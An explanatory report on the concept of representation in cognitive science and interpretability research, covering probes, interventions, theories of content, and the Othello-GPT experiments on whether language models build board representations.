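# What "representation" means, and whether cognitive science's distinctions apply to neural networks

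## What a network's internal states are, and the terms used to describe them

In cognitive science, a representation is a part of a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Psychologists explain how a person recognises a face or plans a route by supposing that the brain holds representations and operates on them. Researchers now explain artificial neural networks in the same way. They write that an image classifier represents curves and dog heads, or that a language model represents the sentiment of a film review, but they seldom say what would have to be true of the network for such a claim to be correct. Philosophers and psychologists debated that question about brains for decades and developed a set of distinctions, but it is not obvious that these apply to networks.

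Interpretability is the field that studies the insides of trained networks. It exists because engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point at the start of their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and trace the work back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn to spread a concept over many of its units, the simple elements it is made of.

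### From an input to an activation

A neural network performs a calculation in stages called layers. The input is a list of numbers, which for a photograph are the colour values of its pixels. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. The result is a new list, with one number for each unit in the layer. The second layer does the same to that list with its own weights, and so on until the last layer produces the output, such as the label "dog" or a probability for every word that might come next. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

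An *activation* is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this computation as $a^{(0)} = x$ and $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, where $x$ is the input and $f^{(l)}$ is the calculation at layer $l$. Each layer's activation depends only on the one before it.

In a very small example, a layer of two units receives a patch of colour with red at 0.9, green at 0.1 and blue at 0.1. The first unit subtracts half the green and half the blue from the red, which gives 0.8. The second halves the sum of all three values, which gives 0.55. The layer's activation is therefore (0.8, 0.55). A grey patch with all three values at 0.5 gives (0, 0.75). The first unit's value is high for the red patch and zero for the grey one, and talk of representation usually starts from facts like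 this. In a trained network, though, nobody picks the weights by hand or knows in advance what any unit responds to.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a separate activation at each layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each layer adds to this activation rather than replacing it, which affects how researchers take activations apart. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes, a layer first adds a contribution from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and then one from a feed-forward block, which works on each token alone. An activation is therefore a running total of what the earlier parts of the model have added, and researchers call this total the residual stream.

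### Directions, probes and interventions

An activation of two numbers can be plotted as a point on graph paper, where the first number is the distance across and the second is the distance up. A direction is an arrow from the origin, such as one that runs 0.6 across and 0.8 up. The distance of a point along this arrow is the product of the two across numbers plus the product of the two up numbers. For the point (3, 1), that is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

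Now imagine a network that sorts photographs of fruit into large and small, and that has a layer of two units. Four photographs give these activations:

| Photograph | Activation | Distance along (0.6, 0.8) | Distance along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Cherry | (1, 2.5) | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| Green apple | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Lime | (0, 1.2) | 0.96 | −0.72 |

Neither unit alone separates red fruit from green. On the first unit, the green apple falls between the two red fruits, and on the second, the lime does. The direction (0.6, 0.8) easily separates red from green, and the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), separates the apples from the smaller fruit. Real activations often have thousands of numbers, too many to draw, but the arithmetic is the same. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks in general give each property its own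 direction and add the results together. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), this hypothesis can unify most earlier analyses of this kind.

In a real network, a researcher has to look for the arrows. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from activations. The researcher collects activations for many photographs, labels each photograph as red or not, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe learns one direction and a cut-off, here perhaps (0.6, 0.8) and 2. If it does well on the test, the information is "linearly accessible" at that layer, as *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) puts it. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be recovered from a layer.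 They found many kinds of information in activations. It is harder to say what one can conclude from the presence of that information, and the fruit network shows why.

Suppose that the last layer computes its answer only from the distance along (0.8, −0.6), with "large" for anything above zero and "small" for anything below. The probe for redness is still right every time, but redness makes no difference to the network's answer. A researcher can show this with an *intervention*, which means stopping the calculation at the two-unit layer, changing the activation and letting the calculation continue. Moving the green apple's activation 1.4 along the red arrow changes it to (2.84, 1.12), which the probe scores the same as the red apple. The distance along the size arrow is still 1.6, so the network still answers "large". Moving the green apple's original activation back by 2 along the size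 arrow changes the answer to "small".

Researchers often do not know which direction to push, so they swap whole activations, a technique called activation patching. They run the network on one input, replace an activation with the one recorded from another input, and observe the output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes this as the main causal technique. In the classic version, described in *Through the Bottleneck*, researchers corrupt the input so that the network gets the answer wrong. They then restore the original activation at one layer and one token, and measure how much this recovers the right answer.

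Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability papers regularly claim more than these methods support. Their example is a chat model refusing a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusals supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since some earlier layer may encode a different property that drives both the activation and the refusal. An intervention can support the stronger claim that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, under the conditions tested. Even that does not show that the activation is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will be the same on new kinds of prompts. In work they cite, a probe was accurate, but pushing activations along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

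### Vehicle, content and format

A mercury thermometer and a printed slip with "20.0 °C" on it can both give the temperature of the same room. Their *content* is what they stand for, that the room is at 20 degrees. The *vehicle* is the thing that stands for it, which is the height of the mercury in one case and the row of digits in the other. The two also differ in *format*, the way a vehicle encodes its content.

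Format matters because it determines which operations are easy. If two mercury thermometers hang side by side, a glance shows which is warmer, and a rise of eight degrees moves the column eighty times as far as a rise of a tenth of a degree. When temperatures are written in digits, the smaller rise can change more of the digits. Going from 19.9 to 20.0 changes all three, while going from 20.0 to 28.0 changes only one. But digits are easier to copy accurately. A chain of clerks can read them to one another over the telephone without losing anything, whereas the height of a column will drift if each clerk redraws it by eye.

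Numerals illustrate the same point within a single family of symbols. Nöth (1997), in *Representation in semiotics and in computer science*, repeats the vision scientist David Marr's example of thirty-seven, which is XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. Writing a zero at the end of the binary numeral doubles the number. Twelve can be added in Roman numerals by pooling the letters of XXXVII and XII and rewriting the result in standard form. Neither method works in the other notation, even though both numerals represent the same number.

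In the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) also ties format to the computations that a kind of vehicle makes possible. He notes that researchers sometimes need to talk about an internal state before they know whether it carries any content. He calls these states "vehicles" too, but "candidate vehicles" is a clearer name. In a network, the candidates include a single unit, a direction in activation space and a region of that space.

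In *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1978), the psychologist Stephen Palmer gives a general scheme for describing such cases. It distinguishes a represented world from a representing world. A full description specifies both worlds, which aspects of the represented world are represented, which aspects of the representing world represent them, and the correspondence between the two worlds. LearnLab's *External representations*, an entry in a teaching wiki, applies the scheme to a weather map. The represented world is the temperatures around the country. The representing world is the picture, which models them with colours, and the correspondence pairs each colour with a temperature. The map may show state borders but leave out cities.

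Palmer requires a pairing in which, in a passage that Nöth quotes, "at least some relations in the represented world are structurally preserved". If $h(T)$ is the height of the mercury at temperature $T$, then $h(T_1) > h(T_2)$ whenever $T_1 > T_2$. The relation "warmer than" among rooms thus becomes "taller than" among columns. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves relations in this way a homomorphism. Palmer formally defines a representational system as the two worlds, each with its relations, and the homomorphism from one to the other. The mapping does not involve the thickness of the glass or the humidity of the room.

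The scheme fits the fruit network. The represented world is the fruit, the representing world is the set of activations, and distance along (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to redness. If that correspondence were enough, the network would represent redness, which is a problem because its answers do not depend on redness at all. *Something old, Something new* (Markman and Dietrich, 2000) lists conditions close to Palmer's, namely a represented world, a representing world and consistent relations between them, and adds that there must be processes that use the information. Of the network's size and redness directions, only the size direction meets all these conditions. Theories of content differ on whether use is necessary and on what else determines what a vehicle stands for.

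### Two senses of "feature"

Interpretability researchers mostly prefer the word "feature", and they use it for both the vehicle and the content. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples from two of the field's best-known papers in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside a network. They also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave "the color red, a left-facing curve, or a dog snout" as examples of a visual feature, but elsewhere in the same paper they described features as "multidimensional manifolds", or curved surfaces in activation space.

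Papers still define "feature" in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space, while *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as the human-interpretable properties that activations encode. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace (one or more directions), whether or not it means anything to humans. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) is more careful than most. It defines a feature as a pattern in the input, a "feature vector" as the direction that encodes the pattern, and a "feature activation" as a number for how strongly the pattern is present.

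This ambiguity matters because the two senses go with different research questions. One question is about content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. The other is about vehicles, such as whether the model represents a curve with a dedicated unit or with a direction spread over many units. Answering one does not settle the other, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues for keeping them apart for this reason. A commenter under Williams's original post was more worried about another ambiguity, between features that researchers find by the statistics of activations and features that they find by their effect on the whole computation. The fruit network has a feature of each kind, redness and size.

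Williams and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers sometimes use "representation" loosely, for any intermediate pattern of activation, whether or not the pattern has a clear job of encoding anything. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several disciplines, advises computer scientists to say which concept they mean.

In this report, "activation" means the list of numbers, whether or not it stands for anything, and "representation" implies that it does stand for something. A "property" is a characteristic of the input or of the world, such as being red. The report specifies the sense of "feature" wherever it might be unclear, because cognitive scientists use the word in their own sense, to mean a part or attribute that many patterns share. For example, Amos Tversky's model of similarity, which Markman and Dietrich use as their running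 example, treats an object as a set of features such as *blue* and *large*, and compares two objects by the features they share and the features they don't.

### Distinctions made for minds

Cognitive scientists also drew three distinctions between kinds of representation. First, in an analog representation, some magnitude of the vehicle varies systematically with the quantity it represents, as the mercury does, while a propositional representation consists of discrete symbols combined by rules, as a sentence does. Second, a system can recognize an input by template, comparing it with stored whole patterns, or by features, checking it for parts or attributes that many patterns share. Third, an unstructured list gives only the items present, such as a circle and a square, while a structural description also states how they are related, such as the circle being above the square.

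Martínez calls the question of what makes an activation, or a direction in activation space, a representation the status question. He notes that many cognitive scientists would call activity in the visual cortex a representation, and that very many would deny that the state of a single ion channel is one. Nobody has drawn up an agreed list of such cases for networks. A second question is whether the distinctions of format made for minds also apply to networks. Every activation is a list of numbers, whether it stands for a temperature, a dog's head or the fact that Paris is the capital of France, so a difference in format like the one between a mercury column and a row of digits isn't visible on the surface.

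## The view that a state represents something only if the system uses it and can get it wrong

The redness direction in the fruit network carries accurate information about colour, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Many philosophers of cognitive science would therefore deny that it represents colour. They hold that a state represents something only if the system uses the information the state carries and the state could in principle be wrong. The argument for this demanding standard starts from how little a correlation establishes.

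### Why correlation is not enough

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the information that one thing carries about another as mutual information, $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where $H(X)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose that half of a set of photographs show red fruit, and that one unit in a network is on for exactly those. An observer has one bit of uncertainty about the colour before looking at the unit and none afterwards, so the unit carries one bit about the colour. But mutual information is symmetric, so the colour also carries one bit about the unit, even though nobody thinks that the fruit represents the unit.

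A state also correlates with many things at once. The unit's value correlates with the colour of the fruit, but also with the light reaching the camera, the pixel values and probably the ripeness of the fruit. Yetman discusses a real example in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. Whatever the probes had detected correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

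The third difficulty is explaining error. If the unit turns on for a green apple under a red lamp, that looks like a mistake. But if the unit stands for whatever it correlates with, then it stands for "red, or green under a red lamp", and it was right. We can add every apparent mistake to what the unit stands for in this way, so the unit can never be wrong.

### What fixes the content

According to Williams and colleagues, a theory of content has to say what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The *informational* account bases content on correlation. It explains how an ordinary physical state could stand for something without anybody interpreting it, and why a successful probe would be evidence of representation. But it has trouble accounting for error. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that a fruit is red only if the fruit really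 is red. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that equating representation with information in this strict sense would rule out misrepresentation, but that other notions of information may not require truth. If a state only has to make redness more likely, it can occur when the fruit is green, but this looser notion still doesn't determine which of the state's many correlates is its content.

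*Teleological* accounts add that the state must have a function. The textbook example is a frog that snaps its tongue at passing flies and also at small pellets. The state that triggers the tongue exists because it led the frog's ancestors to food. A state with a function can fail to perform it, as a heart can fail to pump, so there is a sense in which the frog was wrong about the pellet. Philosophers disagree about what the function is, though. Ruth Millikan holds that the state means food, because the mechanism that uses the state succeeds only if there is food. Karen Neander holds that it means something small, dark and moving, because that is what the mechanism that produces the state responds to. A pellet fits that description, so on her account the frog made no mistake.

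These accounts also make content depend on history. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained network, the new network would give the same answers as the trained one, but on a strict teleological reading it would represent nothing.

*Structural* accounts start from maps. The relations between lines on a street map match the relations between streets, so a driver can use the map to find a route that nobody has driven before. The map can also be wrong, since it can put a street in the wrong place. But structural matches are easy to find. A ring of four dots has the same structure as the four seasons and the bases on a baseball field, and if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost anything matches almost anything. A match also holds in both directions, so the city resembles the map as much as the map resembles the city.

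Nicholas Shea combined these ideas in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) summarises the part most relevant to neural networks. A system has a *task function* when it robustly produces some outcome and learning or selection has stabilised that behaviour. A component represents a property when it carries information about the property that helps explain how the system performs the task. For Shea, the link between the component and the world can be a correlation or a structural match, and it must explain the performance directly.

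In the fruit network, training stabilised correct answers of "large" and "small". The size direction correlates with both the size and weight of a fruit, because larger fruit are heavier. But weight helps explain the correct answers only through its correlation with size, so the direction's content is size. The redness direction explains none of the answers, so it has no content. The size direction is wrong when it leads the rest of the network to treat a cherry as a large fruit.

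Which task to consider remains an open question. Harding points out that the task looks easier to identify for networks than for animals, because engineers write down the objective that training optimises. But a language model usually learns to predict text first and is then tuned for different objectives. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt stabilises a task in Shea's sense.

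### Representations and relays

In a toilet cistern, a float rises with the water and closes the inlet valve when the tank is full. The float's height carries information about the water level, and the cistern uses that information. If the float sticks, the valve closes at the wrong time, which one could call an error. But buoyancy and a lever explain everything the cistern does, and saying that the float represents the water level adds nothing to that explanation.

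In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey generalized from cases like this to what he called the *job description challenge*. Anyone who calls a state a representation should explain what it does in the system that makes it one, beyond responding to one thing and causing another. Ramsey thought that an internal map or model could meet the challenge because the system uses it in place of the thing it represents, whereas a state that merely responds reliably to a stimulus is a relay. He concluded that most of the internal states that researchers called representations in the neural networks of his day were not representations. Ten years later, in a passage that Yetman quotes, he complained that cognitive science was starting to count any state that was causally relevant to processing as a representation, which he called "an utterly vacuous outlook".

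Yetman borrows an example from Shea to show what a representation can add to a physical explanation. A squirrel manages to reach a bird feeder under many different conditions, and a purely physical account of its movements would be different for each attempt. If the squirrel has a goal and a representation of the space around it, one explanation covers them all. Calling the float a representation adds little, because a single physical account already covers every filling of the tank.

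### Harding's tests

Harding wants to turn the demanding view into something researchers can check on a language model, because people explain a model's mistakes by what it represents, and such explanations ought to be testable. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To check this, a researcher has to know what would count as BERT representing a word as a verb, and what would count as it doing so incorrectly.

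She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for different theories and doesn't claim they amount to a definition.

A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. The probe's average loss also gives a lower bound on how much information the activations carry. If half of the words in a test are nouns and half are verbs, each word's part of speech has one bit of uncertainty. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the part of speech.

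To test whether the system uses the information, the researcher changes the activation so that probes become less certain about the property, then checks whether the output gets worse. Harding calls this an *ablate* intervention. It has to make every plausible probe less certain, because the later layers may read the information in a way that any one probe misses. She suggests linear probes, and the smallest probes that work, as a guide to which are plausible. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise the output may get worse only because the intervention damaged something else.

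The intervention must also make the output worse in a way specific to the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If intervening on singular and plural makes the split even, the model was using that information. If the model instead produces "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, the intervention changed the tense, but the model can still tell singular from plural.

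To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with an input on which the model fails. They push the activation towards the true value, here towards "waltzes" being a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word. If a model instead had no representation of nouns and verbs, probes for part of speech would fail on all sentences.

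No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because nobody can train a probe for every other property, and one activation usually carries information about many of them. Harding therefore treats evidence for a representation as a matter of degree. She suggests comparing the side effects of an intervention with those of random changes of the same size.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known system for trying out such tests is a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on records of the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in one game.

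The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from a list of moves such as A4 and H6, each given as an arbitrary symbol. It never received a picture of the board or the rules. After it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games predicted an illegal move in 5.17% of positions.

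*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with an analogy. A creature outside your window has been calling out legal moves in your game. You look outside and find two sorts of seeds arranged in a grid that matches your board exactly. The creature seems to be keeping track of the game, but the seeds could be a by-product. A better test would be to move one and listen for a change in the calls.

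Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside the network, using probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error of linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with one additional nonlinear layer got the error down to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never did better than 25.4%.

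The researchers then tested whether editing the network's activations would change its predicted moves. In each test they took a partial game, picked one square, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified that square differently, for example as black instead of white. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because the network tended to restore the original disc from information they had not changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the edited board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

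This is strong evidence of use. It also suggests that the edits did not disturb the rest of the board, as Harding's condition on side effects requires. The legality of a move depends on whole lines of discs, so an edit that scrambled the neighbouring squares would have led to many wrong moves. The impossible boards are the best answer to Ramsey, because a relay between familiar inputs and familiar outputs would have no basis for predictions there, yet the network's predictions were still right for the board that the activations described.

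The evidence on misrepresentation is less direct. After an edit, the activations encode a disc as black when the record of moves makes it white, and the network makes good predictions for the wrong board. So these activations can be wrong. Harding's test requires mistakes that the network makes without such an edit, and the championship version would be a good subject. Researchers could correct the board encoded in its activations in positions where it predicts illegal moves, then see whether the predictions become legal.

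There was a weak point in the original result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe computed the board itself, when the network had not. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by changing the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These are the best results at any layer in their comparison:

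| Type of probe | Labels | Squares classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple arithmetic explains the gap. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when $m \times t = 1$ and white when $m \times t = -1$. A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ in any proportion, but it can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour from this encoding. It can still identify empty squares. The board starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so on average about 47% of squares are empty over a full game. A probe that got all of these right and picked black or white at random for the others would score about 73%, close to what the linear probes for black and white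 achieved. The nonlinear probe only had to multiply $m$ by $t$, which takes far less computation than working out the board.

The new encoding also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activation at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the older method's 0.12. They could also remove a disc from the board, with 0.02 errors.

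The edits alone can't show that the network represents ownership and not colour, because when black is about to move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours". The evidence for ownership is that a linear probe can easily decode it. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

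Later work has confirmed the main result but complicated its interpretation. Because discs stay where players put them, most of a board might be easy to predict without following the flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probes with a baseline in which no disc ever changes colour. The linear probe for ownership achieved 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they all learned similar features of the board.

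*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates the board and then predicts legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network has a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to have more than one way to predict legal moves. The claim that it "uses the board" is therefore true of the game as a whole, but the board may contribute little to the prediction of a particular late move.

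### Representation or look-up

Yetman uses Othello-GPT to argue against the idea that language models only retrieve memorised patterns. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, and a system that works like such a table should fail on inputs unlike those it has stored. If a language model were a very large table of this kind, there would be no reason to say it represents anything.

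Yetman's standard for representation is similar to Harding's. An internal state represents a feature of the world or of the input if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These conditions are jointly sufficient, and Yetman takes no position on whether they are necessary. They don't refer to a particular task, because a map of Toronto should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city.

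They also leave out misrepresentation. Harding and Shea want correct representations to explain success and incorrect ones to explain failure, but Yetman thinks the connection is less close than that. A driver who reads a perfect map upside down will get lost, while a driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine on the highways. This is a good objection to using failure as a sign of misrepresentation. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a representation must be *able* to be wrong, because the second driver's map is wrong about most of the city whether or not the driver ever leaves the highway.

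The main evidence against look-up comes from another experiment by Li and colleagues. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they trained a network on 20 million games that never began with one of them, C5. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The network still predicted illegal moves in only 0.02% of positions when they tested it on games from outside its training data.

That rules out a table of complete games. It is weaker evidence against a large collection of partial patterns, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The four openings are also rotations or reflections of one another, so the missing games involve the same kinds of captures as the rest.

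In reply to the suggestion that models retrieve approximate matches instead of exact ones, Yetman argues that approximate retrieval is one way of using representations. A translation program might, for example, sort English words by the pairs of letters they contain. Given the new word "kitty", it would output *chaton*, because "kitty" shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat". According to Yetman, such a program compares its input with stored representations of features. The writer Ted Chiang's comparison of language models to a blurry compressed image of the web is also compatible with their using representations, since compression may be how a model forms them.

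This reply makes "representation" a very broad term. If a group of letter pairs counts as a representation, almost the only alternative is exact look-up, and few people think that language models do only that. Ramsey could reasonably ask what the word adds. The edits to the board are better evidence than the missing games, because a store of move patterns gives no reason to expect the right answers for a board that no moves ever reached. Yetman's own position also favours the edits, since no behaviour can settle whether a system uses a representation. For example, someone who collects the children from school by an unfamiliar route may have a map, but may also have tried every street or just kept turning right.

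### Text and the world

Othello-GPT learned only from symbols, as do language models trained only on text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people at either end. The octopus does not know what a word like "coconut" refers to, and it cannot help when one of the people is attacked by a bear and asks what to do.

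One quick reply uses an informational theory. The people who wrote the messages had seen coconuts, so the messages carry information about coconuts, and states that depend on the messages can carry it too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concludes that on such a theory there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. But this reply has the earlier problem of many correlates, since the same states also carry information about the messages.

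The structural reply is that text preserves relations between things, and a model can learn these relations without having encountered the things. Othello-GPT is a modest example. Its input symbols don't indicate which squares are next to each other. But when Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes, with one point for each square, the points formed a shape somewhat like the board's grid. The resemblance was clearer than for an untrained network.

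Colour is a harder case, because a text model has no visual input. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired colour names with the numerical codes computers use for colours. They then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. The model did just as well, at 36%, when they rotated the whole colour space so that every name went with a wrong code but the relations between colours stayed the same.

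Yetman takes this as evidence that the model had learned the structure of colour space rather than memorised the pairs. But the model worked equally well in the rotated version, where the names were attached to the wrong colours, so the relations alone do not determine that "red" stands for red, and something else has to connect the structure to the world.

Harding surveys several candidates that philosophers have suggested. Ellie Pavlick combines the role a state plays inside the model with a causal account of what the model's words refer to. Mollo and Millière argue that the model's task must itself involve the world, and that the tuning of recent models gives them tasks of this kind. Harding sets the question aside and makes representation relative to a stated task. She points out that even if models can represent the world, someone still has to find out which of its properties they represent.

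Researchers disagree about how far Othello-GPT helps with this. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took it as evidence that "LLMs build world models", and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board that plays a role in its predictions, but finds that calling this a world model is not enough to establish Ng's larger claim. Part of the difficulty is the term "world model", which *MetaOthello* (2026) reports is used as a working term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. Taken alone, this definition is close to Harding's information criterion and doesn't mention use.

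Othello is also an unusually favourable case because the rules and the list of moves together determine the position of every disc. A network that processes the list correctly therefore can't be missing anything about the board. By contrast, a newspaper report of a fire leaves out most of what happened, and some of what it includes may be false.

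## The view that no single concept of representation is needed

The redness direction in the fruit network fails the demanding standard because the network's answers do not depend on it. But suppose an engineer wants to build a second program that sorts fruit by colour, using the first network's activations instead of training a new network. The redness direction provides the information this program needs, even though the original network does not use it.

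Pluralists conclude from cases like this that there are several legitimate concepts of representation, each suited to different purposes. Deflationists hold that calling a state a representation can be useful but does not attribute any special property to it. Neither group has to decide whether the redness direction is "really" a representation.

### Information, usable information and used information

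*Use and usability*, a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the existing concepts of representation into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for some goal, in a format the system could use, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the information. Each level suits a different kind of research, so the levels are not a ranking.

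Level 1 is very permissive. By its standard, your heart rate represents how excited you are, and any activation that varies with a network's input represents that input. Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" in this way, which lets them ask whether an activation keeps everything in the input that matters for a task and discards the rest, without first arguing about whether it is a representation.

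But Level 1 has the same problems as correlation, so it can't determine what a state is about or explain mistakes. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for a cup that is on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But the flip doesn't destroy any information, because each position of the cup still produces its own pattern in the eye. Information alone therefore can't distinguish this person from someone without the glasses.

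Signals from the retina already contain the information about which object a person is looking at, but no simple decoder (a model, such as a probe, that recovers a property from a state) can extract it. Later areas of the brain turn it into a form that a linear decoder can read. At Level 2 this processing has a purpose, because it increases the amount of *usable* information. At Level 1 it seems pointless, because no calculation on a signal can add to the information in it, and most lose some.

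Information can also be in a usable format without being useful. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily decodable way, even though texture doesn't help the rat find the food. The same information would be useful if the rat were looking for a place to climb out. A response can also be mistaken at this level. If the job of a face-responsive brain area is to find people, its response to an electrical outlet that looks like a face is an error.

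However, Level 2 depends on assumptions about the task and the decoder, and offers no way to settle disagreements about either. An encrypted file is usable only by someone with the key, and a person's retinal signals are usable by that person's visual system but not by a linear probe. Level 2 also shows only how a system *could* perform a task, which is enough for the engineer with the fruit.

Finding out how a system *does* perform a task requires Level 3. When a monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many parts of its nervous system may carry information about direction, but neuroscientists single out the middle temporal area because stimulating it changes the monkey's judgement. *Use and usability* applies the same test to language models, where a state that correlates with a meaning counts as a representation at Level 3 only if intervening on it predictably changes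 the output. Level 3 also allows a second explanation of the prism glasses, in which the information about the cup's position is intact and usable but the person's system uses it wrongly when directing the hand.

This concept has limits too. A person who memorises a sentence in a foreign language by sound alone has stored something that won't affect how they respond to the language until they learn what the words mean, so Level 3 leaves it out. An intervention may also show that a state matters without revealing its content or format, which is why the argument about what the frog's brain represents has lasted for decades.

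At a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, visitors to a poster about the scheme marked the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. The answers varied widely. Some people thought at a higher level than they published, but nobody did the reverse. The poll was informal, and its respondents had chosen to visit a poster about representation, but it suggests that some researchers believe more about how representations are used than their experiments can establish.

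### What the word does for a science

The philosopher Andrew Richmond, who co-wrote *Use and usability*, makes a more radical argument. His *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* describes the usual philosophical approach as having three steps. First, philosophers notice that neuroscientists rely on the notion of representation, perhaps successfully. Second, they assume that the resulting explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain. Third, they try to define that property. Richmond rejects the second step. A concept can help a science without picking out a property, so he asks what talk of representation allows scientists to do.

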